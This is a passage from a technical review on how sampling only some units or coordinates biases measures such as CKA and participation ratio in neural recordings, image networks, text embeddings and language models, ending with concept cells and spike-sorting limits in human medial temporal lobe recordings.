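Shuffling and debiasing remove agreement that arises by chance, but they can't restore the similarity that a small sample of units hides. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA still comes out too low. If all units have equal variance and there are enough inputs to keep random fluctuations small, then approximately

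measured CKA = true CKA / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/m₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/m₂))

where D₁ and D₂ are now the networks' true participation ratios. Take two identical networks and 100 units from each. The measured value is 0.67 if the networks have 50 dimensions, and 0.25 if they have 300. If one of the two networks is completely observed, only the other one's factor applies, and the values are 0.82 and 0.50.

The bias comes from the denominator of CKA. The numerator multiplies the entries of one Gram matrix by those of the other, and the sampling errors of separate populations are independent, so they average out. The denominator squares each network's own entries, errors included, and squared errors don't average out. The same problem makes the participation ratio too low in small samples.

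The formula also explains why Murphy and colleagues' random matrices could not reveal this bias. The matrices' true similarity is zero, which division leaves unchanged. Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA gives the right answer for them because it corrects for the number of inputs, not the number of units.

Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator of CKA leaves out the terms that cause the bias, as their correction for the participation ratio does. It needs no assumption about the spectrum, which makes it safer for CKA than Kang and colleagues' algorithm. But it doesn't recover the individual overlaps, which CCA restricted to the leading components requires.

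Chun and colleagues tested the corrected CKA on recordings from two monkeys, one with 1,046 electrodes and the other with 960. The recordings covered three visual areas: V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins; V4, an intermediate area; and IT, where neurons respond to whole objects. Comparing two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal should give a CKA of about 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the corrected CKA was close to 1 even with few electrodes. This is better evidence than a simulation, although both sets again lack any neurons that the electrodes systematically miss.

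The corrected CKA between the two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. ResNet18 and CORnet-S also resembled IT less than V1, by a similar factor, so judged against the similarity between monkeys, the models were about equally close to all three areas. Debiased CKA would have hidden this because its bias differed between areas. The bias was small for comparisons with V1, but in V4 and IT the scores were still rising when Chun and colleagues used all the electrodes.

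Comparing several models with one recording is safer. If the experimenter observes every unit in the models, missing neurons lower each model's CKA by the same factor on average, so they don't bias the comparison towards any model. The reversal that Kang and colleagues constructed used CCA over the top components, which missing neurons don't lower by a common factor. Even with CKA, a particular sample can rank two similar models in the wrong order by chance.

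The bias can also create apparent differences where there are none. Chun and colleagues compared how the same electrodes responded to different categories of objects. A low CKA between two categories would suggest that a brain area separates them. Debiased CKA seemed to show such separation even in V1, but the corrected value there was near 1 for every pair of categories. This fits the usual view that V1 responds to simple visual patterns rather than object categories.

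### Does the best score identify the right model?

An accurate score helps choose between models only if the right model scores higher than the wrong ones. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target network and compared them with six candidates, including one of the same design, usually trained from different starting weights. The conditions were favorable, because there was no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues estimate that a sample as sparse as a typical recording would contain only 1 to 200 units per layer.

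CKA was highest for the correct design in every network tested, although some wrong designs came close. The margin was larger with all of the target's units. The networks were also compared using linear regression, which predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. To save computation, the regression used 6,862 random projections of the candidate's activity, the number that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma requires for 3,000 images and a 10 percent tolerance. For several layers, a wrong network scored highest on regression. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, predicted some layers of ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did. A neuroscientist who relied on this score would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections.

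The candidates were also harder to tell apart with 135 images of textures and noise than with about 3,000 images of objects or natural scenes. Han and colleagues attribute this to the kind of image, but the number of images may have contributed. They used ordinary CKA, whose chance level rises when there are few inputs, making right and wrong models look more similar. Regression, which doesn't have this bias, showed the same effect, though 135 images are also few for fitting a regression. The V2 data in Kang and colleagues' test came from the same experiment as these texture images.

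Researchers often want to know which kind of computation a brain uses rather than which exact network matches it. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters across an image, with 14 transformers, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of it. This time the candidates did not include the target's exact design. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably in most layers. With CKA, the groups did not differ significantly in 7 of the 18 layers of a convolutional target, ResNet34, or in 7 of the 24 layers of a transformer target.

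Recording more neurons may not solve this problem. AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different starting weights, so regression scores may already be close to their ceiling. Han and colleagues recommend looking for stimuli to which competing designs should respond differently. For example, testing whether the response to one part of an image depends on distant parts would help distinguish a network with only local connections from one with dense connections.

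## Why can a random part of an artificial layer often stand in for the whole?

A classifier that uses a small random subset of a layer's units is often nearly as accurate as one that uses the whole layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found this in 30 image-recognition networks, most of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a *linear probe*, a linear decoder with one score per class, to each network's last hidden layer. They then fitted new probes to random subsets of that layer's units, drawing five subsets of each size.

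A probe using 20 percent of the 2,048 units in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, stayed within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The five draws gave nearly the same accuracy, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of units. But the number of units a probe needs varies with the task. To keep 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy, one can discard 90 percent of ResNet50's units for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only 20 percent for Flowers, which has 102.

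Converting the reported percentages into numbers of units shows how the requirement depends on the network:

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

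These numbers are coarse because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes. Even so, VGG16's layer is more than ten times as wide as ViT-S/16's but needs less than twice as many units for CIFAR-10. On an easy task, a wide layer looks more redundant mainly because the number of units needed hardly grows with its width. Nanda and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, and the redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer shrank. With only eight units in the layer, the probe needed more than 90 percent of them.

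They suggest that Flowers and CIFAR-100 need more units because they have more classes. This follows partly from how a linear probe works. A probe for ten classes depends on only nine directions in the layer's activity, because adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change which is highest. A probe for 102 classes can depend on 101. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Pets has 37 classes and needs no more units than CIFAR-10.

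### Fewer dimensions than units

Nanda and colleagues explain the redundancy by comparing random units with principal components. A probe on k random units did worse than a probe on the top k components when k was below about 20 percent of the layer, and about as well above that. They conclude that a large random subset captures roughly as much variation as any k dimensions could, though they compared probe accuracy, not variance. If a layer's activity patterns all lie in a flat D-dimensional space, any D units with linearly independent responses determine the activity of all the others, so a probe on those units can do whatever a probe on the full layer can. Real layers meet this condition only approximately.

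Their CKA scores roughly indicate D. In a ResNet50 with *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to correctly classify images that have been slightly altered to fool it, two random subsets of 10 percent of the units had a CKA of about 0.8. In an ordinary ResNet50, each subset needed 20 percent of the units for a similar score. If all units vary equally, Chun and colleagues' formula for CKA with missing units implies a participation ratio of about 50 for the adversarially trained network and 100 for the ordinary one. This would explain why the adversarially trained network also needed fewer units for every classification task.

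Other changes to training had less predictable effects. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more redundant. Varying the strength of dropout from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, even though dropout switches off random units during training, which should encourage a network to spread information over many units. Penalizing correlations between units also made almost no difference.

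Probes on random projections did clearly worse than probes on the same number of random units. This is surprising, because the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances, but it doesn't guarantee this for sampled units. Sampling units can preserve distances better than projecting if κ, the concentration of the differences between patterns, is below 3, but Nanda and colleagues didn't measure κ. The gap may also come from how they trained the probes, since every probe had the same learning rate and 50 passes through the data, which may suit single units better than projections.

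### Removing half of a text embedding

Language models are similarly robust. A text encoder turns a passage into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a search engine can find relevant documents by comparing embeddings. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. For each amount removed, they tried ten random choices of which numbers to remove.

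They report that removing half the coordinates at random lowers performance by less than 10 percent. This held for classification, where scores kept 95 to 98 percent of their original value, and for retrieval with five of the six encoders, where scores kept about 95 percent or more. The sixth encoder, Contriever, kept only 87 percent in retrieval. Using principal components to halve the embeddings usually worked slightly better than random removal, as it did at small sizes in the image networks, but it was ten points worse for Contriever's retrieval scores.

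Takeshita and colleagues doubt that redundancy is the reason. As they trained an encoder, its coordinates became less correlated, but half-size embeddings still kept 98 to 102 percent of the full embedding's score. They point instead to "degrading dimensions", coordinates whose removal improves performance. In the encoder E5-large, 430 of 1,024 coordinates lowered the average classification score, but removing any one of them changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When a coordinate has almost no effect, the score on a finite test may rise or fall by chance when it is removed.

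Averaging may be a simpler explanation. Suppose two texts differ across all 1,024 coordinates, and the differences follow a bell curve. The formula for unit sampling then gives a relative standard deviation of 4.4 percent for a squared distance estimated from 512 random coordinates, so most comparisons between near and far documents would come out the same as with the full layer. The coordinates don't have to be correlated, just as a poll can be accurate when voters decide independently.

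Half of a layer can be a poor substitute for the whole in models that generate text. Takeshita and colleagues removed the first or last half of the last hidden layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, Llama's accuracy fell from 68 to about 58 percent and Qwen's from 72 to 71 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both models fell from about 76 percent to below 5 percent. A likely reason is that a written solution requires many correct predictions in a row. A model that predicts each *token*, a word or part of a word, correctly 97 percent of the time will get 100 in a row right only about 5 percent of the time. Takeshita and colleagues also left the remaining output weights unchanged, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted a new probe to each subset.

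### Coordinates in order of importance

Many recent encoders are trained so that their embeddings can be shortened. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced a method that trains a network to perform well with just the first few coordinates of its embedding, with progressively longer lists, and with the full embedding. This orders the coordinates by importance, so the first k are not a random sample. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that in three such models, the first k coordinates grouped Wikipedia articles and research papers by topic better than k coordinates taken in shuffled order, and the advantage was largest when k was small.

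Embeddings from models trained with the Matryoshka method can remain useful after most of their coordinates are removed. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), an encoder for finding program code kept 99.9 percent of its retrieval score with the first 256 of 768 coordinates, and 84 percent with the first 32. The special training isn't the only reason. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they were trained with the Matryoshka method. The ordinary encoders did as well or better until about 80 percent of the coordinates were removed, and the Matryoshka encoders had a clear advantage only beyond that point.

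Despite its name, the "random truncation" in the 2026 study always removes the last coordinates. This matters little for ordinary encoders, since removing random coordinates and removing the last ones caused very similar losses in the 2025 experiments. But it matters a lot for Matryoshka encoders at small sizes, because their first coordinates vary much more than the others. Nanda and colleagues also found that random subsets of units worked well in a Matryoshka version of ResNet50, but that the first units worked better when only a few remained.

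Encoders also differ in how much performance they lose under heavy truncation. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two large encoders lost little classification accuracy when cut to their first eight coordinates, while E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to its first 128. Retrieval and similarity judgments suffered more than classification, probably because they depend on finer differences between texts.

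An observer who can choose coordinates by testing them needs very few. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) further trained BERT, an early language model with 768 coordinates per token, on eight language tasks. They tried many small sets of coordinates and kept those that did best on separate validation data. The best pair classified the sentiment of sentences with 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 94.8 percent for all 768. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best pair reached 75 percent and the full set 83 percent. For sentiment, the best of just 75 random triples reached 94.3 percent, so many coordinates must have carried the answer.

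### A few coordinates with extreme activations

Random samples can give very different results if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such "rogue dimensions" in four language models. They measured *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two patterns divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 if the patterns point in the same direction. In one layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6 percent of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens.

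Some of these coordinates varied a lot as well as having large values. A large but constant value would do limited harm, because it cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained only about 5 percent of the variance in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions with distances. A random sample without that coordinate therefore has a very different geometry from one that includes it.

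A sample that misses the dominant coordinate may be more useful than one that includes it, even though it misrepresents the layer's distances. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity didn't dominate the predictions. When they standardised the activity, by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, similarities between words agreed better with human judgments. This is easy to do with access to the whole layer, but someone with a sample can standardise only the units in it.

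Newer models have *massive activations*. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as extreme, nearly constant values in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at punctuation-like delimiters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, where they persist until a late block largely cancels them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth adds them and the 62nd removes them. We can therefore learn little about how sampling would work in the middle of a model from tests on the last hidden layer, such as the truncation of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

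These values can distort dimensionality as well as distance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such values, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers, while models without them needed hundreds. Suppose one coordinate holds 90 percent of a layer's variance and the other 10 percent is spread evenly over 300 dimensions. Removing that coordinate raises the participation ratio from about 1.2 to 300.

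The choice of inputs matters too, because the extreme values occur at only a few tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activity over all the tokens of a text in two models, Qwen2 and Phi-3. Almost any two words had a similarity of about 1.000 until the analysis left out the first token. The size of the problem also differs between models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that setting one coordinate to zero in one of Google's Gemma models raised the average similarity between directions for negation in different languages from 0.540 to 0.642. In the study's Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average by at most 0.002.

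Benchmark accuracy may not reveal any of this. In the 2025 truncation study, removing the outlier coordinates from five of the six encoders affected performance no more than removing the same number of other coordinates. The sixth, E5-Mistral, did slightly better without its outliers.

### Small changes that decide a prediction

Directions that seem unimportant can also matter a great deal. A language model multiplies its final activation vector by the *unembedding* matrix to produce a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The matrix has *singular directions*, which are at right angles to one another, and each has a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies activity along it. Model compression methods often discard the directions with the smallest singular values because these affect the logits least.

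Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this assumption on ten language models. Xu replaced the activity along the 5 percent of the unembedding matrix's singular directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length to the activation vector. In every model, changing the activity along these directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. It also changed the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token less probability, several times as much.

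This can happen because logit distance counts all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. For example, a model might consider "cup" and "glass" equally likely after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one of their logits by ε and lowering the other by ε can determine which word the model ranks first. The same change to two implausible tokens hardly affects the prediction, even though the squared logit distance is 2ε² in both cases. Xu found that the weakest 5 percent of directions carried several times their proportional share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

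The effect varies widely between documents. The prediction changed more than under random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The average effect was still large enough to make random removal safer overall, since removing 5, 10 or 20 percent of the directions in order of singular value increased the loss more than removing the same number at random.

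Xu's results show that two activation vectors can be close together, and their logits even closer, yet lead to different predictions. Comparisons based on distance could therefore miss such differences, much as they missed the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' network. Xu suggests that this may affect CKA but did not test it. The results don't show how often a random sample of units loses the distinction between "cup" and "glass", because Xu removed directions rather than units, and a small singular value isn't the same as low variance in the activity.

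### What accuracy on a subset can establish

High accuracy on a subset of units shows that the subset contains enough information to assign the benchmark's labels, but the discarded units may still contain other information. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 units, and a linear probe for CIFAR-10 uses only nine directions in the space they define. The discarded units could differ from the retained ones in any other direction without affecting the result.

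Even if the discarded units are the ones that carry the labels most strongly, a new probe may still work because it can use whatever is left. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the directions in language models that reveal which language a text is in. After ten directions were removed from one model, an existing probe was 92.5 percent accurate. New probes trained on the remaining activity were at least 99.7 percent accurate in every model and condition. A new probe's accuracy therefore measures what can still be decoded, which may differ from what other parts of the network were using.

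An average score can also hide large losses on particular inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that when they dropped units, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, and the probe's predictions became less varied. If a probe on the full layer classifies 100 equally common classes perfectly, a probe on only some of the units can fail completely on ten classes and still keep 90 percent of that accuracy. By the 90 percent criterion, the layer would count as redundant even if the discarded units were essential for those ten classes.

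Individual texts show similar differences. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, reduced a text encoder's embeddings from 384 coordinates to 64 principal components. On average, a sentence kept only about half of its ten nearest neighbours, though sentences whose neighbours stood out clearly from other sentences kept more. But the reductions they tested changed a sentiment classifier's answer for at most about 7 percent of the sentences. Removing coordinates at random would affect different sentences, but an average score could hide those losses too.

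Equal accuracy doesn't imply that two classifiers use the same information, either. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained several probes to tell rhetorical questions from requests for information. On one set of questions from Reddit, two kinds of probe separated the classes about equally well. But only about a quarter of the questions in one probe's most rhetorical fifth were also in the other's. Two subsets of units could likewise support equally accurate probes that rely on different features.

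A more direct test of redundancy is to predict each discarded unit's activity from the retained units on held-out inputs. If the prediction is accurate, the discarded unit adds little for inputs of that kind. In a brain, researchers can run this test only on neurons they have recorded.

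## When does a sample of units miss a feature altogether?

If only k of a network's N units carry a feature, a sample may contain none of them, and then no analysis of the sample can detect the feature. For a random sample of m units, the probability of this is easy to calculate. Each of the k units has a chance of m/N of being in the sample and therefore a chance of 1 − m/N of staying out of it. As long as k is small compared with N, these k events are almost independent, so

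P(miss) ≈ (1 − m/N)^k

Suppose that ten of a layer's 4,096 units carry the feature and the observer reads 400. The chance of missing all ten is 36 percent. Solving the formula for m gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one:

| Units that carry the feature | Share of all units needed | Number in a layer of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,890 |
| 2 | 78% | 3,180 |
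| 5 | 45% | 1,850 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 3% | 120 |

To keep the chance of missing a feature to about 5 percent, a sample must contain about three of the feature's units on average, since the chance of drawing none is about e⁻³ unless k is very small. If a fixed share of the network carries the feature, the required sample size doesn't depend on N. When that share is 1 percent, about 300 units are enough, whether they come from a layer of ten thousand units or a brain region with a billion neurons. But if a fixed number of units carries the feature, a network ten times as large needs a sample ten times as large.

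Detecting a feature takes fewer units than measuring it. Suppose ten of 4,096 units contribute equally to the difference between two patterns. An observer needs about 3,720 units to estimate the squared distance between the patterns to within 10 percent, but only 1,060 to have a good chance of including at least one of the ten.

These numbers apply to random sampling. If the ten units are neighbours and the observer records a single patch of the network, the patch will usually contain most of them or none, so the chance of a miss is nearly as high as for one unit. The formula also requires every other unit to be irrelevant to the feature, which isn't true of features in superposition.

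### Features that few inputs activate

Even a recording of every unit will miss a feature that no input activates during the experiment. If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it is inactive on all of T random inputs is (1 − p)^T. For a 95 percent chance of at least one active input, T has to be about 3/p. That is 300 inputs for a feature active on 1 percent of them, 3,000 for one in a thousand, and 3 million for one in a million. More are needed if the inputs resemble each other, as sentences from the same document do.

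A unit that doesn't respond to any input in a sample may still respond to others. If it doesn't respond to any of 100 random inputs, an observer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it responds to less than about 3 percent of inputs.

To see a feature, an observer has to sample both a unit that carries it and an input that activates it. Suppose the feature carried by ten of 4,096 units is active on one input in 1,000. The chance that 400 random units include at least one of the ten is 64 percent, and the chance that 1,000 random inputs include at least one that activates the feature is 63 percent. Because the units and inputs are chosen independently, the chance of seeing the feature is 0.64 × 0.63, or about 41 percent.

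| Units observed | Inputs presented | Chance of seeing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 56% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 56% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 400 | 10,000 | 64% |
| 1,270 | 3,690 | 95% |

Reading every unit raises the chance only to 63 percent, and presenting ten times as many inputs raises it only to 64 percent. These figures are also optimistic, since they count a single response by a single unit as success, and in noisy data an observer would want several responses before believing in the feature. To get at least three active inputs with 95 percent probability, T has to be about 6.3/p, roughly twice as many inputs as are needed to get at least one.

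### Why variance and distance don't reveal the gap

Most of the checks in earlier sections rely on variance or on distances averaged over all pairs of inputs. A rare feature hardly affects either, even if it greatly changes the units' activity when it is active.

Suppose a layer's activity varies along 50 directions with a variance of 1 in each, so the average squared distance between two patterns is 100. Now add an unrelated feature that, when active, shifts the activity along a 51st direction by a squared distance of 100. If one input activates the feature and another doesn't, the expected squared distance between their patterns doubles. But if the feature is active for a fraction p of inputs, only a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs differ in this way, or about 2p when p is small. The feature adds a variance of 100p(1 − p).

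| Inputs that activate the feature | Pairs of inputs affected | Variance added to the original 50 | Participation ratio (50 without the feature) | CKA between the layer with and without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9 | 27 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 51 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 50.2 | 0.9999 |

When one input in ten activates the feature, leaving it out changes both the participation ratio and CKA a great deal. When one in a thousand does, the participation ratio changes by 0.4 percent and CKA by 0.01 percent. In that case, a plot of either score against the number of units would level off whether or not the sample includes the feature. Comparing two halves of the sample wouldn't reveal the omission either if both lack the feature's units.

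Statistics that emphasise extreme values are more sensitive to rare features. Skewness, which measures how far a distribution's tail stretches to one side, is about 1/√p for a unit that is on for a fraction p of inputs and off for the rest. It rises as the feature becomes rarer, from about 10 for a feature active on 1 percent of inputs to about 32 for one active on 0.1 percent. The sample still has to contain the unit and an input that activates it.

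*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted, 2025) reports a possible example from recordings of 736 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories. People studied a list of items and later had to distinguish them from new ones. The neurons' average firing didn't differ significantly between old and new items, but the responses to old items had a longer upper tail (skewness of 4.17 versus 3.05). This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the strongest 0.25 percent of responses, about 180 out of 72,538.

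The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, as it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The difference was clearer (p = 0.004) when the analysis included only old items for which a neuron's firing had risen from relatively low to relatively high when the person first studied them.

### Neurons that respond to one person

*Concept cells* are the best-known candidates for concentrated, rare features in the brain. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, that each responded to different pictures of one person or landmark. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes one neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston next to Brad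 Pitt.

These recordings come from people with epilepsy whose surgeons implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, explain that concept cells also respond to a person's written or spoken name. Neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things, so fMRI, which averages over neighbours, can't detect these responses. The lack of clusters helps researchers who record single neurons, because it makes a local sample nearly as good as a random one.

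Researchers disagree about what the cells represent. A 2025 study proposed that some of them respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting responses. If the proposal is true of many cells, each of them responds to a range of similar faces, and more cells respond to any one face than the idea of a concept cell suggests.

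Whether a cell looks selective, or responds at all, depends on which pictures are shown. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that fired 45 percent of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge, one of twelve shown. Without that picture, the neuron would have seemed quiet and unremarkable.

Experimenters can improve their chances by first looking for pictures that units respond to. In the most recent large study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) first showed each of 17 patients 100 to 150 pictures. They kept up to twelve that produced responses, made a story out of them, and then tracked 1,415 units overnight. Here a unit is a set of spikes that appears to come from one neuron, though it sometimes combines spikes from several.

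Of these units, 339 responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one. Only 86 responded to both a picture and the matching written name, which was the study's criterion for a concept cell. Niediek and colleagues note that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the study had included the right concept. We also can't use these proportions to estimate how many neurons respond to a typical concept, because the pictures were selected for producing responses.

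### How many neurons respond to one concept?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated this number from the data behind the 2005 discovery. They defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all possible stimuli to which it responds. Before looking at the data, they treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value proportional to

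a^s (1 − a)^(S − s)

Recording a single neuron reveals little about its sparseness, a. If the neuron responds to none of the 88 pictures in an average session, the mean estimate of a is 1/90, or 1.1 percent, but values a hundred times smaller fit the data just as well. Waydo and colleagues therefore assumed that all neurons have the same sparseness and analysed the neurons from each session together, about 42 on average. For each possible value of a, they calculated how many pictures should activate at least one of these neurons and compared this with the number that did.

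Averaged over 34 sessions with 1,425 units, the estimated share of neurons responding to a typical picture was 0.54 percent when a response had to exceed the neuron's usual activity by five standard deviations. With a threshold of three, it was 1.2 percent. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so at 0.54 percent about 5 million of them respond to a typical picture. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them. By this estimate, a concept cell shares its concept with many other neurons and responds to many other concepts. A random sample of about 550 neurons would have a 95 percent chance of including one that responds to a given picture.

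The assumption of equal sparseness doesn't fit the data well, though. If every unit had a sparseness of 0.54 percent, an average session should contain 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that activate at least one of them. Waydo and colleagues found 16.4 such pictures but only 7.9 responsive units. Half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, which suggests that a minority of units respond much more often than the rest.

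Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this idea on a later dataset that included 1,194 hippocampal units, with an average of 97 pictures per session. They compared a model in which all neurons have the same sparseness with one that has two groups. The best fit for two groups had 6 percent of neurons responding to 2.6 percent of pictures, and the other 94 percent responding to only 0.1 percent. This table shows the number of units that each model predicts, calculated from the fitted values:

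| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | Predicted with one group | Predicted with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

A single level of sparseness can't explain both the many silent units and the few that respond to several pictures. A model with two groups of units, each with its own sparseness, explains this pattern in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, but fits less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. The two groups may also be a simplification of a continuous range, since the data can't distinguish groups with similar sparseness.

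In the two-group model, about nine in ten of the very sparse neurons stay silent for a whole session. Measuring the sparseness of one such neuron directly would take thousands of pictures. Magyar and Collins could estimate the group's sparseness only because 1,194 units and 97 pictures give more than 100,000 chances to observe a response.

Responsive neurons are therefore an unrepresentative sample. The more active 6 percent of neurons make up about 39 percent of those that respond to any picture, and nearly all of those that respond to three or more. Across both groups, a neuron responds to about 0.25 percent of pictures on average. At that rate, an observer would need about 1,200 random neurons, instead of 550, for a 95 percent chance of including one that responds to a given picture.

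### Neurons that recordings leave out

These estimates cover only neurons that the electrodes detected. Waydo and colleagues call theirs an upper bound, partly because they used pictures of things that patients knew well, and partly because electrodes detect few of the neurons around them. In the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires, but researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. If the unidentified neurons never responded to any picture, the true sparseness would be around 40 times lower.

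Experimenters miss some neurons because they tend to look for active cells when they place an electrode. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out that having to search suggests fast-firing neurons are uncommon, since hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* argues that permanently implanted arrays avoid this bias because nobody positions them to find active cells. But an array can't detect a neuron that doesn't fire during the recording.

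Other neurons disappear during *spike sorting*, the step that assigns each spike in an electrode's signal to a neuron by its shape. In *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) tested this step on 95 simulated recordings, each with 2 to 20 neurons near the electrode. Three experts sorted the spikes without knowing the true number of neurons. They identified almost every neuron when there were only a few, but never more than about 8 to 10 on average, even when there were 20. Most errors came from merging two or more neurons into one.

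In the simulations with many neurons, the experts missed about 80 percent of the quiet neurons (those that fired less than once every two seconds) and about 50 percent of the rest. A quiet neuron produces few spikes, and the sorting tends to assign them to a more active neuron with a similar spike shape. About a fifth of the simulated neurons were quiet, but at these miss rates, only about a tenth of the identified neurons would be quiet.

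Real recordings are probably worse, because the simulations left out overlapping spikes and neurons that fire less than once every ten seconds. Merging also makes sparse neurons look less selective, since a unit that combines two neurons responds to pictures that drive either one. When Magyar and Collins allowed for this, the difference between their two groups grew.

Methods that don't depend on spikes find many more silent cells. In *juxtacellular* recording, the experimenter places a pipette against a single cell and can inject current to check that the cell is able to fire. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 such recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region, in rats exploring an enclosure or a raised track. Of these, 163 were from silent neurons.

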